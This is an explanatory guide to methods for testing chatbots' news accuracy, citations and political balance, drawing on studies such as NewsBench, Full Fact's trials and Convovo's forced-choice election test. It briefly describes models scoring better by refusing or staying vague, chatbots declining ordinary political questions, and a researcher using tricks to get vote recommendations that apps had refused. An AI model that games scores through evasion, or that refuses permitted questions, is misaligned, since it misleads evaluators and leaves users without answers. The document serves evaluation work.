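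This test was harsh. Another question attributed a figure of 53 per cent to the Heritage Foundation, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that chose 53 per cent failed, although a user would have learned the right number with the wrong source. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reasoning identified 78 per cent of the false premises, but the model got only 46 per cent of the questions right. In an ordinary chat it could have pointed out the mistake, which it couldn't do by picking a letter. Suzgun and colleagues call these results suggestive and don't present them as a measure of everyday use. Still, real users do misremember the news, and GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time.

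### The same test in other languages

All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives error rates of about 16 per cent in Hindi and 5 to 8 per cent elsewhere when the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, is excluded.

The models understood Hindi well, but their searches often led them to English pages with different details. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 per cent, but the model found an English industry site that gave 10 to 12 per cent and answered 10. The two sources may have been counting different things, so part of the Hindi gap reflects disagreement with one article, which is not necessarily error. The Hindi service also ran more local, transport and education stories, which were harder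 for the models in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

Testers can avoid the problem of different stories by translating one set of questions, as the EBU's members did, but some of them will then be asking questions that few speakers of their language would ask. The comparison is cleaner in a country with two widely spoken languages. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products and reported significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions about the American midterm elections.

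### Public website or developer interface

A tester who uses the public website sees what users see, but has to type in each question and copy out the answer, and the website may not show which model wrote it. A program using the API can send thousands of prompts overnight, request an exact model version and log every setting, but most of the public never uses the API.

Published studies sometimes blur the difference between a chatbot's app and its API. Suzgun and colleagues say they studied the production systems that hundreds of millions of people use, but they sent their questions through APIs. They conclude that the most widely used chatbot was the least accurate of the leading ones, based on GPT-5's score of 85 per cent. ChatGPT users may have had a different model as well as different search settings. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to classify the errors.

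The dispute over a trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, shows how much it can matter whether answers are collected through an API or an app. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions about dubious claims to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 just before publishing their own fact checks. In five months they found 39 major errors, including some where models identified AI-generated pictures as real. Full Fact used the API because it couldn't tell which model versions people had in their apps.

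OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. This is a serious objection, because a model that can't open a link has to answer without access to the picture. Google said Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them.

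Google's retest is inconclusive, however, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online for Gemini to find. In Full Fact's own trial, several models that had made errors answered correctly once the fact checks appeared. The models were not all old, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's latest generation at the time, made seven of the errors that Full Fact lists from before the fact checks were published.

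To compare the website and the API fairly, a tester would put the same questions to both on the same day. Wang and colleagues did this with benchmark questions and found a gap of 3.4 points, but pictures in breaking news could easily produce a larger one. A tester who needs the API for thousands of prompts can at least enter a few dozen of them on the website by hand and publish the difference.

### What a free user gets

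A brand name can cover several products. Google offers answers through the Gemini chatbot, through AI Overviews at the top of its search results, and through AI Mode, a separate search page. Gardner's study treats these as separate products. The EBU tested only the chatbot, because AI Overviews often didn't appear for questions about current news and AI Mode was not yet available outside the United States.

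The model behind a chatbot can change during a test, as it did for free ChatGPT users in August and October 2026. Usage limits can also trigger a change within an afternoon. In 2025, free ChatGPT switched to a smaller model after a user reached a message limit on the main one. A tester who asked 30 questions in a row might have got answers from both models and recorded them all as GPT-4o.

Paying for a better model doesn't always reduce the number of wrong answers. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including the free and paid versions of Perplexity and Grok, for the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found every original article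 within the first three results, but the AI tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37 per cent of the time and Grok 3 was wrong 94 per cent of the time.

Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. Suppose a free chatbot gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 20, while the paid version gets 55 right and 40 wrong and declines 5. Which version scores better depends on whether the tester counts correct answers or errors. The Grok comparison also doesn't separate the effect of price from that of the model's age, because Grok 3 was new and still in its trial phase.

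This result may not hold for current chatbots. Free ones had almost stopped refusing a few months later, when the EBU recorded only 17 refusals to 3,113 questions. OpenAI's own figures from August 2026 also conflict with the result. They imply that the paid GPT-5.6 Sol gave about a sixth fewer answers with a factual error than the free GPT-5.6 Luna (32 for every 38). That is a fairly small benefit for the price, at least on the prompts OpenAI chose.

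### Search, location and earlier messages

For questions about the news, web search matters more than the choice of model. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, turning search off lowered the models' scores on the American and Canadian questions by between 31 and 46 points. Grok 4 went from less than one error a day to 12 out of 25. Even with search on, over 70 per cent of errors arose because the model had found the wrong source or nothing useful. Many chatbots also determine automatically whether a question needs a search, so testers should note both whether search was available and whether the chatbot used it.

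A chatbot's search results depend partly on which websites allow the AI company to access them. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, which may mean only that Anthropic respected the BBC's wishes. A test built from BBC articles therefore favours companies that collect them anyway. The EBU's members avoided this problem by lifting their blocks.

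Search results also vary by location. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, and they suspect the models therefore found more English pages than they would have for a user in Delhi. Testers who want to know what users in India see should send their questions from India, or at least through a connection there.

Earlier messages can affect an answer too, because the model processes the whole conversation before it replies. The EBU's testers opened a new chat for every question. Some chatbots also use information from previous chats, so a clean test needs a fresh account or the memory switched off. These precautions make the chatbots easier to compare, but they also make the test less like everyday use. Someone who has spent months complaining to a chatbot about immigration may get a different answer from the one rated for the published ranking.

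Any instruction the testers add becomes part of the question. The EBU asked chatbots for the broadcaster's own material to see how they handled it, but did not mark them down for using other sources. Suzgun and colleagues told the models to put their choice in a set format. In 137 of the 1,497 errors, or 9 per cent, the model had found the right information but garbled the format, a mistake no ordinary user would have noticed.

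### Asking the same question again

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and its search results change as new pages appear. The Tow Center asked each question once and warned that anyone who repeated the test would probably get different answers.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is about such changes. Its staff put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the repeated answers by hand on five criteria:

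- factuality
- transparency, which includes naming good sources and admitting uncertainty
- timeliness, meaning that the information is current
- consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Despite the title, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

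Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers from each chatbot. These are plenty to show how consistently a chatbot answers those questions, but they are much less useful for judging its answers on other subjects.

Consistency alone is also a poor reason to rate a chatbot highly, because a chatbot can repeat the same wrong figure for ten weeks, and it should change its answer on the day the government changes a benefit rate. Testers therefore need to know why an answer changed. If they ask a question five times within an hour and get different answers, the cause is probably chance. If the answers agree within each day but differ between Sunday and Monday, the more likely causes are new web pages, an update to the chatbot or a change in the facts.

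Publishing a fact check doesn't always make a chatbot's answers accurate. In Full Fact's earlier trial, Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said that Britain had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its fact check, Grok dropped that claim but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. A rater who checked only for the original error would have recorded an improvement.

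Publishing a test's results can change the answers chatbots give later. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity will release its results in full, and the October report already includes the questions with model answers. Outsiders can check the marking, but chatbots with web search can also find the answers. If scores on the same 22 questions rise in later reports, Full Fact will need some unpublished questions to show that the chatbots have improved beyond those questions.

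### What to record for each answer

Many of these problems are manageable if the testers keep good records. They can't go back for the details later, because by then the company may have replaced the model. For each answer, they should save:

- the exact prompt, including any added instructions, and its language
- the date, time and country from which they asked
- the product and channel (website, app or API), and whether the account was free, paid or logged out
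- the model name or API version, or a note that the product didn't show one
- whether search was available and whether the chatbot used it
- whether the chat was new, and whether memory or personal settings were on
- how many times they had already asked the question, and any notice about usage limits
- the full answer with its links, and where in the text each link appeared
- copies of the cited pages, which may change or disappear before a rater checks them
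- refusals, error messages and failed attempts, with the reason for any answer they left out.

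## Scoring factuality

Testers score the factuality of saved answers in three main ways. They ask an expert for an overall rating, have journalists look for significant errors, or split each answer into separate claims and check each one.

An overall rating is the quickest way to score factuality. The experts who worked with Dragomir and colleagues gave each answer a single factuality mark from 1 to 5. An expert can take off more for a wrong account of a war than for a misspelt name, and may notice a false statement that a web search wouldn't reveal. But a 4 might mean that the answer had one wrong date, that several statements sounded doubtful, or that the expert never gives a 5. Readers also can't tell which figures the expert looked up and which just seemed right.

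The journalists in the EBU's study looked for particular faults, which makes their verdicts easier to dispute. The broadcasters' *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) uses examples from the study to illustrate eight kinds of inaccuracy, including invented facts, outdated facts, muddled chronology and false generalisation. ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" as seven, which was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity stated that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, although he was prime minister for four of them. The Lithuanian journalist who marked that answer called it fundamentally wrong, but another might have called it a minor slip because Putin held power throughout. The share of answers with significant errors therefore depends on how easily each journalist thinks readers are misled.

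Claim checking needs fewer judgements of this kind, because each claim gets a yes or a no and all claims count equally. It is also the easiest of the three methods to automate, so large benchmarks use it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the basic method using biographies. They asked three systems to write about 183 people, and freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Other freelancers checked these facts against English Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58 per cent, and Perplexity, which used web search, scored 71 per cent. Sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checking cost about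 $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. Its best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the answer into facts, runs web searches for each one and judges whether the results support it. Web search let testers check answers about subjects other than people with a Wikipedia page. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a method that leaves out claims nobody can check. NewsBench draws on all three methods.

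**Extracting the claims.** The invented reply about a voter ID law, which gives 2021 as the year of a law passed in 2023, contains about five claims:

- The state requires voters to show photo identification at the polling station.
- The state passed its voter ID law in 2021.
- Supporters say that the law prevents fraud.
- Supporters say that the law raises confidence in elections.
- Voters without a passport or driving licence can apply for a free identity card.

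Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the answer, because the checker may search for it separately. It should also appear only once, because otherwise a single sentence can raise or lower the score several times. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a text about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

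Some scoring methods drop statements that a search can't verify, such as opinions, advice and figures of speech. SAFE extracted statements such as "I am 1000% better", but VeriScore keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. Three people compared the claim lists from the two methods and preferred VeriScore's 93 per cent of the time. NewsBench first collects everything that might be checkable, then keeps only claims that are self-contained, specific, limited to one assertion and faithful to the original answer.

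**Verifying each claim as of the answer's date.** In the EBU's test of May and June 2025, Copilot stated that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited an article from 2023, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO by then had 32 members. It is also a mistake to mark an answer wrong because of later events. An answer from September 2026 that named GPT-5.6 Luna as the default model in free ChatGPT was correct, even though the statement became false in October. NewsBench's AI judge therefore receives the question, the full answer and its date, and can search the web.

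The checker also needs a rule for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, and the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of chatbot. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55 per cent of the claims and contradicted 2.8 per cent (nine claims). For the remaining 42 per cent they were inconclusive, often because no page mentioned part of the claim. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues had experts mark claims false only when the evidence clearly contradicted them, and true otherwise. These 320 claims would score 55 per cent under VeriScore's rule and 97 per cent under NewsBench's. NewsBench's false-claim rates of 1 to 4 per cent therefore don't show that its models are ten times as accurate as those in older studies, though they are probably a good deal better.

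FActScore reports the share of claims that the evidence supports, which is 80 per cent for the voter ID reply. It would be 75 per cent if the extractor had merged the two claims about supporters. NewsBench also reports the share of answers without any false claim, a test that the reply fails. Both measures give every claim the same weight, so a mistake about the year of the law counts as much as one about what to bring to the polling station, although only the second could stop someone from voting.

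### Mistakes by the checker

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested VeriScore on answers from several versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When VeriScore was run twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, VeriScore's verdicts were correct for 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected.

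Scores also depended heavily on the evidence used to check claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia doesn't mention everything that is true about a person. A tester who checks chatbots against a fixed collection of documents will give lower scores to those that make true claims the documents don't include.

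The AI judge in NewsBench is also better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. Even the human experts agreed only moderately on which claims were false. Forum AI asked senior fact-checkers to review over 200 claims that the judge had called false and other experts had called true. In 60 per cent of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Wilde and colleagues consider about 85 per cent of the judge's "false" verdicts correct or defensible, including those on claims that experts had also called false.

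This is partly reassuring, but the experts' rule was to give ambiguous claims the benefit of the doubt, so some of the defensible verdicts break it. The remaining 15 per cent are plain mistakes, which can badly distort a score when a single false claim is enough to fail an answer.

### Why longer answers fail more often

Suppose that each claim in an answer has the same chance *p* of being false and that the answer contains *n* claims. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance that all the claims are true is (1 - *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one false claim is therefore

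1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*

With an error rate of 4 per cent per claim, an answer with 5 claims has an 18 per cent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 56 per cent chance. The table applies the formula to NewsBench's results for the model versions of 10 May 2026.

| Model | Claims per answer | False-claim rate | Answers with a false claim, by the formula | Answers with a false claim, as measured |
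|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |

Grok has a lower false-claim rate than Claude, yet slightly more of its answers contain an error. Part of the reason is that Grok makes 19 claims per answer and Claude 17, which gives Grok more chances to get something wrong. If both made 19 claims, the formula would give an error in 57 per cent of Claude's answers and 50 per cent of Grok's. With 17 claims, Claude's figure falls to 53 per cent.

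Length doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the formula still predicts more flawed answers from Claude than from Grok. The measured rates for all four models are also lower than the formula predicts. Both facts suggest that errors cluster. A model that relies on an outdated page may name the previous pope as the current one and also give the wrong age, nationality and latest journey, but these errors make only one answer flawed. Some subjects are also much harder than others, so a model can make many errors on an obscure conflict and none on the health service. Variation in answer length lowers the measured rate too, because an extra claim adds less risk to an answer that already has thirty claims than to one that has three.

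Claude's errors seem to cluster more than Grok's. Multiplying the number of claims per answer by the false-claim rate gives about 0.73 false claims per answer for Claude and 0.69 for Grok. Flawed answers average about 1.8 false claims for Claude and 1.6 for Grok. These figures are rough because Forum AI calculates the percentage of false claims in each answer and then averages those percentages. One false claim in a three-claim answer therefore adds ten times as much to the rate as one in a thirty-claim answer. If more of Claude's errors were in short answers, its false-claim rate would rise without any increase in flawed answers.

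Length matters far more in the comparison between Grok and Gemini. If Grok made 11.5 claims per answer, as Gemini does, the formula would give it about 34 per cent instead of 50, close to Gemini's 30. A company could considerably improve its model's pass rate by telling it to write less.

Mistakes by the checker add up in the same way. If an answer contains 17 claims, all true, and the checker wrongly flags 2 per cent of true claims, the chance that it flags none is 0.98^17, or 71 per cent. It would therefore mark about 29 per cent of such answers as flawed. *EAVer* (2026) presents a checking system that groups related claims instead of checking each one alone. It also measures how often a checker accepts unsupported claims, on the grounds that this error matters most. That may be right for someone deciding whether to trust a single statement, but rejecting true claims can easily do more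 harm to a pass rate based on long answers, because those answers contain so many true claims.

NewsBench's judge flagged only 0.85 per cent of GPT-5.5's claims, so it can't have wrongly flagged 2 per cent of that model's true ones. But the judge ran partly on GPT-5.5, which may be more likely to accept its own statements, so it could have been stricter with the other models. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of their true claims and none of GPT-5.5's, answers with no false claims would fail about 16 per cent of the time at Claude's length and 11 per cent at Gemini's. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 32 percentage points higher than Claude's and 16 points higher than Gemini's, so it would probably still lead with a bias of this size, though its lead over Gemini would be much smaller.

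The obvious remedy is for people to recheck the flagged claims. NewsBench's figures imply that the four models made about 190,000 claims and that the judge flagged roughly 6,000 of them. Checking them all would be a lot of work, but a random sample of a few hundred from each model would show whether the judge treats the models equally. Using a second judge built on another company's model would take even less work.

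### Omissions and misleading framing

If the invented reply about the voter ID law gave the right year, every claim in it would be true and it would get a perfect factuality score, even though it never mentions the law's critics. In a similar example from Min and colleagues, every statement in a short biography of Mary I of England is supported, but the biography leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most research on long answers has measured only whether the claims are right, and much less has checked whether the answer is complete.

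SAFE and VeriScore are meant to reward completeness, with a score called F1@K. *P* is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and *R* is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both *P* and *R* are high. With a target of 20, an answer with five claims, all true, has a *P* of 1 and an *R* of 0.25 and scores 0.40. An answer with 30 claims, nine of them false, has a *P* of 0.7 and an *R* of 1 and scores 0.82, though few people who wanted to know how to vote would prefer it.

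This has affected real rankings. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a test by the SAFE researchers in which Claude 3 Haiku had the most accurate claims, with 92.8 per cent supported. On F1@K with a target of 64 claims, however, it scored 73.5 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. Both models are old, but F1@K would still penalise a concise chatbot. NewsBench's pass rate penalises long answers instead, so a chatbot's rank can depend on which of the two measures a tester picks.

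F1@K also counts facts whether or not they are relevant. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long biographies. When they stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. Another weakness is that VeriScore sets the target at the median number of claims in the answers being compared. Changing which models were included moved the score of an identical answer by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

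For contested subjects, a list of points that a good answer must include would work better. An expert would write the list before seeing any answers, and for a question about voter ID laws it would include the main objections to them. This takes more work per question than an automatic count, and testers have to decide whether a missing point lowers the score for factuality or for balance. The broadcasters' toolkit puts omissions under context, separate from accuracy.

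Framing can mislead even when nothing important is missing. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot implied a causal link between the public reaction and Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump. The toolkit counts this as an inaccuracy because there is no evidence of such a link. But a program that split the passage into "the gesture drew public criticism" and "Musk resigned as an adviser" could rate both claims as true. It would catch the error only if it also extracted the implied causal claim.

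### Refusals and vague answers

An answer that makes no claims, such as a refusal, can't contain a false one. FActScore leaves refusals out of its score, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate alongside it. In NewsBench, a refusal would pass on factuality.

A model's factuality score can depend heavily on how the scorer treats answers that contain no checkable claim. Amatya and colleagues tested one model that training had pushed towards one-word answers, most of which contained no such claim. The model averaged 10 per cent when they scored the answers without claims as zero, and 78 per cent when they left them out.

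Refusing more questions can also make a model look more factual, even when it gives fewer correct answers. On 1,000 hard factual questions, a version of Llama declined 81 per cent and got 18 per cent of the rest right. After training with a method meant to improve factuality, it declined 85 per cent and got 21.5 per cent of the rest right, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4 to 3.2 per cent.

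Chatbots now refuse few ordinary news questions, as the EBU's test showed, but they still sometimes refuse political ones. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer questions from two political quizzes. A tester scoring factuality should mark a chatbot down for declining to state the current law on abortion, but not for declining to give an opinion on it.

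Vague answers are harder to spot than refusals. "Waiting times have risen in recent years" is much less likely to be wrong than "the waiting list grew by 12 per cent last year", but it also tells the user much less. If both are right, a claim checker counts each as one true claim. It may instead discard the first as too vague to check, which doesn't lower the chatbot's score. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by avoiding dates, names and figures, which are often what the user wanted.

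Counting the claims per answer helps show whether a chatbot scored well by saying very little. GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate in NewsBench and made 13.9 claims per answer, more than Gemini's 11.5, so its lead didn't come from saying very little. Testers should publish this count along with the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, so that readers can tell whether a chatbot is accurate or merely cautious.

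### Sources

Testers need to score sources separately from factuality, because a claim can be true even if the page it cites doesn't support it, or false even if it cites an excellent newspaper. They also need to be clear about what they are scoring. The EBU's journalists asked whether the cited source supported the claim, while NewsBench scores the kind of publisher.

In NewsBench, an AI judge classifies each cited source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags news outlets whose editorial independence a state has compromised. The listed examples include Russia's RT, China's CGTN and Qatar's Al Jazeera, while the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle count as independent despite their public funding. Some testers would disagree about Al Jazeera, and removing it from the list could noticeably change the results for questions about the Middle East. The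 formula for scoring these types and flags does not yet deduct points for invented sources, and the score does not depend on whether the cited page supports the claim.

It is therefore less surprising than it seems that Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the best sources, came only third for factuality. The news report *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* found that, on foreign policy, ChatGPT cited state-controlled media 51 per cent of the time and Grok 44 per cent. Someone who treated citations of RT or CGTN as a sign of false claims would have been most suspicious of GPT-5.5, the most accurate model.

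Four models are too few to show that sources and accuracy are unrelated in general. The comparison also doesn't show whether Claude's well-sourced answers are more accurate than its badly sourced ones, which would be more useful to know when reading a particular answer. Min and colleagues compared sentences within one product, the early 2023 version of Perplexity. It gave citations for 36 per cent of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6 per cent of those that Wikipedia didn't support, so cited sentences were about as likely to be supported as uncited ones. That test didn't consider the quality of the sources, and Perplexity has changed a great deal since.

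Readers may want to know that an answer relies on a political campaign, even if the answer is accurate. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results of NewsGuard's September 2026 audit of websites that look like local newspapers but belong to partisan networks. NewsGuard put election prompts involving twelve such sites, six on each side, to seven chatbots and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2 per cent cited at least one of the sites, and in 7.7 per cent a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

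ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8 per cent of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2 per cent each), Claude (50), Gemini (41.7), Meta AI (37.5) and Grok (29.2). If NewsGuard collected the same number of answers from each chatbot, it collected 24 from each, which matches the percentages. On that count, ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 answers and Grok in 7. The other five cited them in 9 to 13 answers, so their order could easily change in a second test.

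The 48.2 per cent comes from prompts on subjects that these sites covered, so it is not an estimate for election questions in general. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, which gave the chatbots' searches more to find. The audit therefore does not show that the chatbots favour the left. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

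A month later, Huo (2026), a journalist at the American public broadcaster NPR, found much the same problem with a different set of sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* reported that ChatGPT was using these sites in answers about important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan". Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann.

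A claim checker might find every statement about McCann's plan true. An AI judge that scores publishers could also class the Beacon as journalism, because the site presents itself as a local news outlet and labels its pages as news articles. To notice the problem, a tester would have to look at what else the site publishes and try to find out who runs it, which NPR attempted without success.

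## Scoring neutrality and balance

Neutrality and balance are easy to confuse, because answers that fail on one often fail on the other. The invented reply about a voter ID law contained no partisan words but left out the law's critics, so it was neutral without being balanced. A reply about the minimum wage could cover pay, jobs and prices fairly but fail on neutrality by concluding that Congress should raise the wage. Some tests of "political bias" detect only one of these faults, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing which.

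### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. Word choice alone makes neutrality difficult. A chatbot answering a question about people who live in a country without permission has to choose a term for them, and "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" are each associated with one side of the debate. It also has to choose which argument to put first and which to leave out.

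Many scholars regard staying in the middle as taking a position too, one that tends to benefit the stronger side, as the Washington Post's Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people than about neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to approximate neutrality. In one procedure, a series of questions sorts the user's query by type, and the type determines which approximation to use. Testers can sort queries the same way and judge each answer by a standard that suits the query. Most of the methods below use one standard for every answer, which makes them simpler to run but also easier to criticise.

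### Political questionnaires

Political questionnaires, which place a chatbot on a scale from left to right, have been in use since the first tests in 2023. Brookings gave them to seven chatbots, five mainstream and two overtly political. Except for Grok, the chatbots had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington. Questionnaires suit tracking over time because they cost little to run and are easy to repeat.

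Political orientation quizzes are not well suited to judging whether a chatbot is neutral. In an influential 2024 criticism, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers depend heavily on how each statement is phrased, as Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. A model might agree that "the rich are too highly taxed" and also agree with a paraphrase of the opposite view, so its position on the scale partly reflects the quiz's wording.

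There is also no good reason to treat a quiz's zero point as neutral, a problem that Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. The zero point depends on which statements the quiz writers chose.

### Forced choices between candidates

A more direct test is to ask a model whom to vote for. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 through their APIs, with web search on. Each prompt named a race, asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. Convovo asked each model about 479 races, three times per race, and collected 1,437 answers from each.

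Excluding refusals and choices of other candidates, GPT picked the Democrat 97 per cent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 per cent of the time. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, GPT refused 313 times and picked a Democrat or a Republican 1,111 times, choosing the Democrat in 1,082 of those cases. Grok refused 375 times. As a share of all answers, GPT recommended a Democrat 75 per cent of the time and Grok recommended a Republican 66 per cent of the time.

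Local opinion did not explain the chatbots' choices. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

A forced choice can show the direction of a model's lean but gives little information about its strength. A model that slightly prefers one party may choose it in every election, as a voter might. GPT's 97 per cent could therefore come from either a strong preference or a weak one.

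Convovo then repeated the test with search off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's lean comes from its training and Grok's from what it searches for. He may be right, but the second test changed both search access and the information provided about the candidates. Grok's API also added about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) to every request, and the researchers could neither see nor remove them.

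OpenAI replied that the test used "a prompt explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation" and that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Convovo's results support the second point, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. Parikh later used simple tricks to get recommendations from the apps, and these recommendations largely matched the API results. He argues that the lean could also affect less direct conversations, such as those about which election issues matter most. To test this, Convovo would have to ask the apps such questions without demanding a choice.

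### Counting each side's arguments

Schaul used another method for the Washington Post's test, published in June 2026. He used APIs to ask the models behind several chatbots 30 policy questions from an earlier academic study. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 of its 30 answers (80 per cent), both sides in five and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini gave both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57 per cent of its answers and gave only left-leaning arguments in the other 43 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning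 ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

The Post asked every question five times to check whether the answers were stable, and had a small AI model classify the results. The model agreed with the reporter 98 per cent of the time, which shows that people and machines can apply the categories consistently, but not that 30 words are enough for a fair answer. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

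*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tested the objection by removing the Post's restrictions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Test conditions (2026) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat under the Post's conditions | similar | 38.0% |
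| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

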